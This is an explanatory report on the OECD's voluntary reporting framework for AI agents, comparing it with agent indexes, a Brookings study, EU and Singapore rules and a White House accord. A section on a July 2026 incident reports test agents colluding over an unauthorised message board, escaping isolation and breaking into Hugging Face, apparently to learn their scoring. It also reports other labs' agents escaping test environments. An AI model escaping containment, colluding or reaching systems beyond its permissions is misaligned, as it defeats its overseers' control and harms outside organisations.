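The four agents in the last row are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper gives the number as two, but the main findings give four.) The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts these four among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. The other nine have no published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

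Disclosure varied widely. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one. Chat products had 44% of their safety entries empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 66% for business platforms.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". The figures support the claim that disclosure is poor, but they do not show how many developers lack safety practices. The researchers wrote "none found" when they saw no public information and "none" only for confirmed absence. They also relied on documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed some in other languages.

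### Why the figures on risk assessment differ

In Russo and Choi's post for the OECD, 77% of the organisations with agents report specific practices for identifying risks from agents' capabilities. In the Index, only 13% of agents have a safety document of their own. Both figures can be right, because the studies differ in almost every respect:

| | HAIP reports | OECD interviews | AI Agent Index |
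|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Organisation | Organisation | Agent |
| Selection | Organisations volunteered | 25 of 74 approached agreed | Researchers chose 30 of 95 candidates |
| Source of the answers | The organisation | The organisation | Public documents, as judged by researchers |
| Main subject | Practices in place | Experience, including difficulties | Published information |
| Period | June to September 2026 | Published September 2026 | Up to the end of 2025 |

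The difference in what the two sources cover probably matters most. The OECD's form covers practices and does not require companies to publish their test results. A company that tests its agents every week but publishes nothing can therefore tick the OECD's box and still have an empty field in the Index.

The OECD also counts organisations, while the Index counts agents. A company that publishes a safety document for one of its three agents would count as one organisation out of one in the OECD's figures, but as one agent out of three in the Index. The four agents with safety documents come from three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's platform for building agents is also in the Index, but is not one of the four.

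Two of those three companies completed version 2.0, and Google almost certainly did too. The companies that disclosed most in the Index thus also reported to the OECD. With only three companies, this is weak evidence that volunteers are more open than other developers. Microsoft and Salesforce also reported to the OECD, but neither has an agent among the four.

Timing could explain some of the difference, since the OECD collected its reports at least five months after the researchers stopped collecting data. Some developers may have introduced new tests or published more about old ones in that time. The next edition of the Index could also draw on the OECD's reports, which are public. A ticked box might then fill a gap in the Index about whether a safeguard exists, but the Index would still lack the test results.

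Differences between the samples are easier to see in figures on agent use. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Among the organisations that reported to the OECD, 84% build or deploy them. The OECD's figure is higher even though McKinsey's also counts organisations that were only experimenting. A year's growth may explain part of the difference, but many of the OECD's respondents sell AI products or advise others about AI, so they were always likely to use agents more than companies in general.

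### Approval and stopping

In both the interviews and the Index, developers and deployers often treat payments as a special case. Staufer and colleagues found four agents that ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. ChatGPT Agent, for example, needs the user's permission at checkout. Three agents that write software or run commands ask for approval before sensitive operations such as changing files.

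The Index also includes agents that work with very little supervision, which seems to conflict with the interviews. Once a user gives Perplexity's Comet browser a task, it proceeds without further approval, and the user cannot easily intervene until it finishes. Six business platforms can run agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes and work with nobody involved.

Most of this conflict arises because the studies examined different things. For business platforms, the Index rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, while interviewees described how their own organisations used agents. HubSpot Breeze requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. The Index would give a product one rating even if some firms used it cautiously and others carelessly.

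The autonomy scales also differ. The Index uses five levels based on the user's role. At level four the user approves actions, and at level five the user only watches. On the OECD's four-level scale, level four means that no human is involved. A "level four" agent in the Index may therefore have more supervision than one in an OECD paper.

The researchers found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If the shop had separate agents for complaints, fraud checks and payments on such a platform, it would have to shut down all three to stop a faulty payments agent, but it could still tick the OECD's box for human oversight.

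### Disclosure to customers and websites

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Business platforms generally leave this to the business using them, so the supplier of the online shop's refund agent would expect the shop to tell people about it. If the shop thought question 26 of the OECD's form was only for developers, both companies could leave it blank, and a reader would not know whether the shop's customers are told.

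The Index also covers whether websites can identify the agents that visit them, which question 26 does not. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable technical details that a website can use to identify them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and use internet addresses like those of human visitors. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check that they came from it. The shop could recognise a refund claim from ChatGPT Agent but might mistake one from another agent for a human customer's.

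At least five companies have both a version 2.0 report and an agent in the Index: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Comparing a company's report with its Index entry avoids the problem of different samples. For example, the Index found that Salesforce and other suppliers of tools for building agents generally offer optional safeguards and publish little about built-in ones. If Salesforce ticked the box for limits on an agent's actions, the next question would be whether those limits apply by default or only after a customer switches them on.

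## How far can the answers be trusted?

The OECD does not check whether the reports are true. It states in the disclaimer on its public list that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" their content before publication. Each organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its report.

Organisations that report are also listed under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. The listing does not mean that the OECD endorses their practices or AI systems, or certifies that they comply with the Code of Conduct. If the online shop mentioned its listing on its website, a customer would know that it had completed the questionnaire, but not whether its refund agent was safe.

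During the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD told participants that its staff would check whether each organisation was based in an eligible jurisdiction, had answered every question and had provided working links. Staff would not assess the substance of the answers, so an organisation could pass all three checks with a false account of its agents. The OECD also reserved the right to request supporting information that was not public.

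Participants in the pilot had to attest that their answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge. This requirement forbids lying but not honest mistakes. For example, a compliance manager might report that all the company's agents have spending limits, without knowing that a developer removed one agent's limit last month. In a company with agents in thousands of product releases, mistakes like this are probably more common than lies.

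### Can the OECD remove an organisation?

Under the pilot's rules, the OECD could delist an organisation on any of four grounds:

1. It was not based in an eligible jurisdiction.
2. It had not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
3. It did not respond in time when the OECD asked for a further submission.
4. It acted in a way that did not match its report, or gave information that was not accurate to the best of its knowledge.

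Only the fourth concerns whether the answers are true. The OECD did not explain who would investigate or how much evidence it would need. Since its staff do not check the content, they would probably learn of a false answer only from a journalist, a customer or an employee.

The one-year rule no longer seems to apply, since the OECD (2026) now only invites annual updates. Nine reports from 2025 are still on the public list, although they are more than a year old and have not been replaced. The oldest, from West Lake, dates from 17 March 2025.

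It is unclear whether the other three grounds still apply. Neither the current disclaimer nor the OECD's overview page for version 2.0 repeats them, but the OECD has not announced that it dropped them. There is no sign that it has ever used any of the four, and the list still has all 25 reports from 2025 and all 31 from October 2026. For now, an organisation that exaggerates is more at risk from bad publicity than from action by the OECD.

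### What one organisation does to a percentage

Even if every answer were true, one organisation would change a December percentage by almost four points, because the OECD counted only 26 organisations. The last column of the table below gives the range if the OECD had counted one organisation fewer or one more.

| Reported practice | Organisations | Share of the 26 with agents | Share of all 31 | Range with one fewer or one more, out of 26 |
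|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks from agents' capabilities | 20 | 77% | 65% | 73% to 81% |
| Covering agents in risk management throughout a system's life | 16 | 62% | 52% | 58% to 65% |
| Assessing risk at the level of the whole system | 8 | 31% | 26% | 27% to 35% |

In their post for the OECD, Russo and Choi base their 77% figure on the 26 organisations with agents, which is sensible because the others have none to assess. Describing it as "77% of reporting organisations" would overstate the share by 12 percentage points.

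The base of 26 is also uncertain, since question 14 is broad enough to include some ordinary chatbots. Suppose three of the 26 organisations have only a chatbot that searches help pages. If none of the three is among the 20 that identify risks from agents' capabilities, the share would be 20 out of 23, or 87%. If all three are, it would be 17 out of 23, or 74%.

New reports could change the figures just as much. The OECD added four in November. If all four organisations have agents, the 77% could become anything from 67% (20 of 30) to 80% (24 of 30). A change of this size in the full analysis would not be evidence of a trend. "Twenty of 26" is clearer than "77%" because readers can see how small the group is.

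### Why a margin of error would not help

If the 26 organisations were a random sample of all organisations with agents, the margin of error (a 95% Wilson interval) would run from 58% to 89% for the 77% figure and from 17% to 50% for the 31% figure.

Those ranges are wide, but they still understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if every organisation was equally likely to be in the sample, and these organisations volunteered. Suppose 1,000 organisations use agents and half of them have a certain safety practice. If 3% of those with the practice report to the OECD, but only 1% of those without it do, the OECD receives 15 reports from the first group and five from the second. It would find the practice in 75% of the reports, although the true rate is 50%.

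Collecting more reports would not correct this. With 10,000 organisations and the same reporting rates, the OECD would have 200 reports and still find 75%. The formula would give a margin of about six points either way, so the result would look more precise but still be wrong by 25 points.

The 3% and 1% are invented, and nobody knows the real reporting rates. The OECD counted all 31 organisations, so it does not need a margin of error to describe that group. The errors that matter for that description are in the organisations' answers and in how Russo and Choi counted those answers.

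### What "eight describe" means

The form has no box for system-level risk assessment, so the 18 organisations that do not describe one may still do one. Eight organisations describe one, but the total number that do one depends on how often such organisations mention it. If four in five mention it, the total is about ten. If only half do, it is about 16. The reports do not contain enough information to choose between these estimates.

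The count of eight could also be too high. An organisation may describe an assessment it plans to carry out, or one it has tried on a single product. Readers might disagree about whether to count a company that covers every part of the system except memory.

Ticking a box is much easier than describing a practice, so the form's design may explain part of the gap between the 20 and the eight. If the OECD added a box for system-level assessment, the count of eight would probably rise even if no organisation changed what it does.

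### The Brookings and CDT study

The most detailed outside review of the framework is the January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, published it with the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit. The study covers version 1 of the framework, so it does not assess the 2026 reports.

The researchers read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people, and interviewed people who had helped to design the framework, members of civil society groups, and staff at major developers and deployers. They deliberately included people who knew little about the framework and organisations that had chosen not to report, whereas earlier studies had drawn mostly on participants.

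The survey's respondents came through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The survey is therefore a good source of complaints and suggestions, but a poor guide to how common any opinion is.

Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which have reported to the OECD. One of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings, and the study is quite critical of how large developers answered.

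The reports were hard to compare, partly because eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six as deployers, and ten with a mixed or different approach. About a third relied on references to their own earlier answers. A third also used links heavily, in some cases instead of an answer. A linked page can change after publication, so a reader in 2027 may not be able to tell what a company was reporting in 2025.

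The study found no clear agreement on who the reports were for. A business choosing a supplier needs test results and known limitations, while a member of the public needs a plain summary. Deployers could benefit significantly from the reports. For example, if the online shop knew the reports existed, it could compare those of three suppliers before buying its refund agent.

Even the more detailed answers were mostly general and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or other results. This was partly because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something.

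Bogen and colleagues found that a reader usually could not tell whether an answer was true. They did not inspect any company's systems, so they did not establish that any answer was false.

They made a long list of recommendations, and version 2.0 matches some of them:

| Recommendation | In version 2.0? |
|---|---|
| Fit the questions to an organisation's role and size | Yes for role; stating size is optional and does not change the questions |
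| Combine structured and open questions | Yes |
| Use follow-up questions to get more detail | Largely; new items cover who approves a system for use and which bodies oversee risk |
| Provide examples of good answers | Only brief examples within some questions |
| Add quantitative measures | Barely; organisations can name the metrics they use, but no field asks for the results |
| Separate current practices from planned ones | In a few places, such as the follow-up to question 26 |
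| Let readers filter reports by type of organisation, size and topic | No; the filters are keyword, country and reporting period |
| Show which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked | No |
| Have organisations name their intended readers | No |
| Link updates to major changes or incidents | No; the OECD invites an annual update |

The OECD may not have taken the first two ideas from this study, since participants in the first round had already asked for a simpler form and separate tracks. The tick-boxes make reported practices easier to compare, as Rendtorff-Smith, Russo and Choi write in their November post for the OECD, but version 2.0 does much less about verification. It has a box for red teaming by independent third parties, and organisations may mention outside testing when they explain how they decide to release a system. But it has no question about whether anyone outside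 the organisation has checked the report itself.

The missing filters should be easy to add, because the OECD already collects each organisation's role and, optionally, its size. A shop could then find application developers with fewer than 50 employees without opening every report.

### A test case: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while the OECD was collecting the reports, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, described its investigation of the agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

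OpenAI says in its own account, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, so that it could measure the full extent of the risk. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. They got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research systems.

Question 8 of the form covers this kind of control. The OECD lists 15 security measures for testing AI systems, including isolated test environments, test networks closed to outside access, and limits on outgoing internet connections. An organisation ticks every measure that applies to "any" AI technology it develops or deploys, so one well-isolated test of one product is enough for a tick.

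OpenAI had answered a similar question in its 2025 report, 15 months before the break-in. It wrote that certain tests took place in environments that met high security standards, particularly tests of unreleased models, tests with sensitive data and red-team exercises that needed a controlled setting. It said it secured these environments by restricting access to approved users, keeping logs and monitoring them.

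The answer may have been accurate, but most of it is about keeping out unauthorised people and protecting sensitive information. It gives no detail on how OpenAI would stop a model from reaching outside the test environment to attack another company. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI wrote that it used monitoring to "track and enforce safe behavior" by advanced agents. A reader in 2025 could not have told from either answer how well the controls would work.

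OpenAI's second report came out on 2 October 2026. Whichever boxes the company ticked under question 8, they cannot show whether its isolation worked. OpenAI had controls in July that were meant to isolate the agents, so it could truthfully have ticked the box for isolated environments on the day of the break-in. The OECD does not ask how an organisation tests its isolation or whether that isolation has ever failed.

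The OECD lists OpenAI's report under the third quarter (July to September) but published all 31 reports on the same day. The list does not show whether OpenAI completed its answers before or after the break-in.

OpenAI has since changed its safeguards. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools, and that the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

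These changes could greatly improve safety without changing which boxes a company ticks. The company could explain them in its written answers, but it would not have to.

The form also doesn't require an organisation to list its incidents. Its questions cover how the organisation uses incident reports, whether it keeps internal records and whether it looks for root causes. A company that had a serious failure could answer them all truthfully without mentioning it. If updates had been linked to major incidents, as Bogen and colleagues suggested, the July break-in would have prompted a new or revised report.

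This case does not show how often reported controls fail. It is well known because the failure was serious, and tests with reduced safeguards are riskier than most everyday uses of agents. But the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post from 4 December, refers to recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI, escaped their testing environments. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported to the OECD twice, and Google almost certainly has too, while Meta has never reported. So taking part in the framework doesn't guarantee that a company can contain its agents.

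### The case for unverified reports

A public statement from a named company can be useful even if nobody checks it before publication. Readers can compare OpenAI's 2025 answer with the events of July only because the company published it. Customers can ask a supplier to prove what it reported, and employees can notice when a report doesn't match their work, so a company that knows this has some reason to be careful about what it reports.

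How well this works depends on the practice:

| Reported practice | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Publishing documents about a system's limitations | Follow the link and read them |
| Paying people who report security flaws | Look up the programme and its terms |
| Telling users that an agent is acting for them | Use the product |
| Limiting, monitoring and logging what agents do | Get access to the company's systems, records or staff |
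| Isolating systems during tests | Get the same access, or wait for a failure to become public |

Public scrutiny is therefore weakest for the controls in the last two rows, which matter most for agents. A large customer might negotiate access to a supplier's records before signing a contract, but a shop with five employees would have to rely on the supplier's own account.

Outsiders face the same problem with other promises by AI companies. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, assessed whether OpenAI was keeping the agreements it made when it restructured. The group could compare OpenAI's conduct with published terms, but found that much of the relevant information was not public.

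The other main argument for leaving reports unverified is that heavier demands could drive organisations away. Two auditors spending a week checking each report would add 80 hours of work, at least 20 times the three to four hours needed to fill in the form. OpenAI could handle this easily, but a consultancy with fewer than ten employees might stop reporting.

Some evidence supports this concern. Several participants in the first round strongly objected to a proposal to score their reports, and Bogen and colleagues warn that asking for too much detail may discourage smaller companies. But objecting to scoring is different from objecting to fact-checking, and the OECD has not tested whether verification would make participants leave.

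Some information now may also be better than complete information later. The OECD post on uncertainty describes a dilemma for governments, which must either act on limited evidence or wait for conclusive data that may arrive too late to prevent harm. Governments can use unverified reports to learn which controls companies say they use and where to ask further questions. The reports are a much weaker basis for deciding that no further questions are needed.

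How much verification the reports need depends on what people use them for. A shop that copies a good idea from another company's report loses little if that company exaggerated how well it follows the idea. But if the shop buys a refund agent because the supplier reported strong controls, a false answer could cost it thousands of pounds. Publishing reports unchecked would be much harder to justify if one report counted in every jurisdiction, as Salesforce proposes in its article for the OECD. At present, the OECD's disclaimer rules out treating participation as compliance with any other framework.

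Bogen and colleagues' proposal on audits would avoid most of the extra cost. Organisations would state which parts of their reports an independent auditor had already checked, who the auditor was, when they did the work, and what they found. Companies with no audit could say so and still take part. Some might dislike admitting this in public, but it would take only a few minutes. A shop comparing two suppliers would then know which answers an auditor had checked.

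## How do the reports relate to laws and other rules on agents?

Submitting a report does not satisfy any law. The OECD states on its public list that taking part is voluntary and does not amount to compliance with other frameworks, "whose scope and expectations may vary". A company therefore breaks no rule by not reporting, and it cannot give a regulator its report in place of a document the law requires.

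A report could still matter in a legal dispute, because many countries ban misleading claims to customers. Suppose a supplier reported that its refund agent had a spending limit, and an online shop bought the agent for that reason but later found it had no limit. The shop might be able to use the report as evidence against the supplier.

Three other sets of rules cover some of the same topics. The EU has a law on AI, Singapore has published advice for organisations that deploy agents, and six American companies have signed an accord with the White House.

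| | Report to the OECD | EU rules on general-purpose models | Singapore's framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Eligible organisations that volunteer | Companies that provide the models | Organisations that choose to follow it | The six companies that signed |
| What it covers on agents | Risk assessment, controls and disclosure | Severe risks from the model, including loss of control | Limits, approval, testing, monitoring and training | Models that get into other systems |
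| Who checks | Nobody | The European Commission | The organisation itself | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| What can follow a failure | Bad publicity, possibly delisting | Orders, recalls and fines | No penalty under the framework | No legal penalty under the accord |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, are currently its most important rules for agents because most agents run on such models. The rules apply to the company that provides the model, so the shop with the refund agent has no duties under them.

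*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes two tiers of duties. All providers must meet the baseline requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have further safety and security duties.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives providers a way to meet both tiers. They may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). All of them must still comply with the Act, including Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

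The Code's safety rules concern models more than agents. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, lists four risks that providers in the upper tier must always manage:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

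Loss of control is the closest of the four to the OECD's questions about agents. A provider has to send its safety framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office could learn from these documents whether a model tends to resist being shut down, but not whether the shop's £500 limit works, because the model's provider probably doesn't know about the limit.

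The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model and have a model recalled. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The OECD has no comparable powers over an organisation whose report is false.

Other parts of the Act are closer to the OECD's questions about controls. For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act requires logs and human oversight, which are two of the four categories of control in item 14.A. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a guide on a personal website, amendments from May 2026 delay most of them until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys until 2 August 2028. The amendments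 had not yet been officially published when the guide appeared. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

### How far do the OECD's questions overlap with EU law?

*Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 OECD post by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, examines the overlap using a comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. CeSIA found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 refer to requirements that the Act or the Code also covers. Of these, 58% align strongly or partially with the EU rules.

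The second percentage is a share of the questions counted in the first, so about 46% of all the questions align at least partly with EU requirements. If CeSIA counted the 31 numbered questions, about 25 touch on EU requirements and about 14 of those align at least partly. Where alignment is only partial, a company may still have a good deal more to write. The percentages cover the whole questionnaire, not just the ten items on agents.

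The overlap is most useful to companies that have already prepared documents for the EU. Ségerie and Salter explain that a company that has signed the Code of Practice can reuse much of its evidence in its OECD report. For example, a model developer that has described its testing to the AI Office could adapt that description for the OECD in an afternoon. Reusing an OECD report for the EU is riskier, because a company can complete the OECD's form with ticked boxes and general descriptions that would not satisfy a regulator.

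Anyone can read an OECD report, but the safety documents under the Code go to the AI Office. A regulator can therefore see more detail about the most capable models than the public can, and the shop can't use the safety documents because it never sees them. A company may be franker with a regulator that can keep its secrets and fine it than on a public website that its competitors read.

Firms outside the rules on general-purpose models can also use the OECD's form. For example, RATP, which runs the Paris metro, can report on how it uses agents without having built a model. The Code of Practice offers an EU company in the same position little guidance on which controls to put on an agent it has bought.

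### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers guidance to organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, presents the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses on deploying agentic AI responsibly. The minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026.

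IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has recommendations in four areas:

1. **Assess and limit the risks first.** Decide whether a task suits an agent at all, then restrict the tools and systems that the agent can reach.
2. **Keep people accountable.** Divide responsibilities clearly, including with suppliers, and require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.
3. **Use technical controls.** Test agents before deployment, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards.
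4. **Prepare the users.** Tell them what the agent can do and which data it can see, and train staff to supervise it without losing their own skills.

IMDA counts a system with a single agent as agentic AI, so its advice would clearly apply to a shop with one refund agent. The shop might be unsure whether question 14 of the OECD's form also applies to it.

For the first area, IMDA lists factors that make a mistake more likely or more harmful. The refund agent has several of them. It reads messages from strangers, has access to customers' personal data, can spend money the shop may not get back, and comes from an outside supplier. IMDA would not forbid the shop to use it, but these factors are good reasons to start with small refunds.

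IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version added system complexity and the use of outside suppliers to the risk factors, and a discussion of what can go wrong between agents. In one of its examples, which could apply to the online shop, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount.

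The new version also has more advice on reviewers who approve everything out of habit. IMDA suggests monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. If the shop's employee approved all 20 large refunds in ten minutes every day for three months, the manager should at least check whether the employee was reading them. The OECD's form has no field for override rates or response times.

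### How one company divides the work

IMDA's case studies show the kind of detail that is missing from a tick-box. Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its own internal IT requests. Before introducing it, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

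| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Complete the task without an engineer |
| 30% | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections between systems | Find the cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, release of new software | Nothing; people do the work |

A reviewer also audits a selection of the first group every two weeks. The table shows that the agent acts on most requests without an engineer checking them first, and readers can judge whether the division is sensible. Password resets, for example, are easy to reverse, but an attacker who obtained one could do harm before the next audit. Because Dayos supplied this account, it is evidence of how the company designed the system, not of how well it works.

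*Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes the framework as a best-practice guide. Organisations do not have to follow it, and IMDA can't fine them for not following it. Singapore's other laws still apply to what organisations' agents do.

An organisation could sensibly use Singapore's framework to choose its controls and the OECD's form to report them, but neither would assure an outsider that the controls work.

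### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) have promised to let outsiders check their controls. Their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

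1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives reports from the auditors.

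The signatories also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This promise covers one of the most serious things an agent can do, although the accord does not use the OECD's categories for agents. The promise followed several incidents, including OpenAI's in July. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

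The OECD's form does not establish whether a company's isolated test environments work. An auditor could check this, for example by trying to break out of them.

The companies set dates for all this at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
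| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Present a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

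As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company may also hire its auditor a month before it has to have any minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have little to measure the company against. The board committee could meet on the day the standards are due, when it would have a plan to discuss but few results. The companies have not firmly promised to hold that meeting either. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" hold it.

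None of the five deadlines is for publishing an auditor's findings. If the board keeps them private, the public could know less about a control that an auditor has tested than about one that a company has only described to the OECD.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions possible future laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding". Those involved disagree about how much more is needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

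Three of the six signatories, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have never reported to the OECD, while Microsoft and Salesforce have reported but have not signed the accord. The accord covers some large developers that the OECD could not persuade to report, but not the thousands of businesses that use their models to run agents.

### What supporters say the reports are for

Besides the OECD's stated aim of monitoring how organisations apply the Code of Conduct, companies and other supporters have put forward more practical uses.

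Salesforce wants a single public report to count in every jurisdiction, and its argument concerns duplicated work and customers. Paula Goldman, its chief ethical and humane use officer, argues in a July 2026 article for the OECD that fragmented rules, with different definitions of risk and transparency, are one of the main obstacles to adopting AI responsibly.

Suppose a supplier sells the same refund agent in three countries and spends 40 hours on the documents for each, or 120 hours in total. If it could write one shared account in 40 hours and add ten hours of local detail per country, the total would fall to 70 hours. That saving is plausible, but it depends on all three governments accepting the shared account, which they don't have to do.

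Goldman also presents transparency as a competitive advantage. A shop choosing between two similar refund agents might well prefer the supplier that had published its controls. Publishing them helps the supplier only if customers know the reports exist and can understand them. Customers could also end up choosing the supplier with the most persuasive report instead of the one with the safest agent. Salesforce, which contributed to the design of version 2.0, would gain if customers and governments gave the reports more weight.

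Other organisations may be the reports' most natural readers. Futurium's *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, a community post on a European Commission platform, recommends the reports as a benchmark for internal policies and risk management. A metro operator about to introduce agents could look up how RATP describes its own arrangements and get a useful idea, even without being certain that RATP follows them perfectly.

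### Should reporting stay voluntary?

Business at OECD, which represents employers' and industry groups at the OECD, gave the framework qualified support from the start. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), published the day before the first reports were due, called the framework a promising potential tool and described reporting as "on a voluntary basis at the discretion of individual organizations". The group also wants countries' rules to work together, since this helps companies that operate across borders.

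In an October 2025 post listed on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, Nicolas Miailhe, Robert Trager, Amanda Craig and Hector de Rivoire argued instead that voluntary reporting is more flexible than the alternatives and better able to evolve with the technology. The framework's history partly supports this. The OECD had no questions about agents in February 2025 and had ten items on them by May 2026. The EU, by contrast, needed legal amendments just to change the dates of its high-risk rules.

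The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that the companies with the most to hide can otherwise stay silent. In a June 2025 essay in *The New York Times*, Amodei called for a national standard requiring developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test them and reduce their risks. That September, California's legislature passed SB 53, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

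Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé point out in their December post for the OECD that companies know much more about their AI systems than policymakers do. This problem strengthens this argument, although they take no position on the framework. Voluntary reports narrow the gap only where a company chooses to. A law could make every company answer the same questions, but it could not guarantee informative answers, because companies might hand the form to their lawyers and write as little as the law allowed.

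In their Brookings study, Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification of what organisations disclose, without a legal duty to report. They would use incentives to attract more participants. This approach keeps the framework open to small firms, but a company with weak controls could still avoid it.

The two sides partly have different companies in mind. The case for compulsory, audited disclosure is strongest for the largest developers, because their models are in many products and they can easily afford an auditor. It is much weaker for a consultancy with six employees and one agent that sorts email. The EU already makes a similar distinction with its two tiers, and the White House accord covers only six companies.

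Businesses that use agents for consequential work fall between these groups. The shop's refund agent can do real damage even if an auditor has approved the model behind it, because the shop decides what the agent may spend and who watches it. The EU's rules on general-purpose models and the accord don't cover those decisions. The OECD's form and Singapore's framework do, but nobody checks the results. A law requiring every such shop to publish an audited report would be out of proportion to the risk. A narrower duty, such as keeping logs of agents' payments, might be easier to defend.

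### Does anyone rely on the reports?

There is no well-known case of a government basing a decision on one of the reports, or of a buyer choosing a supplier because of one. Some may have done so privately, since companies rarely publish their reasons for picking a supplier. The clearest regular user is the OECD, which analyses the reports for the G7 and other interested readers.

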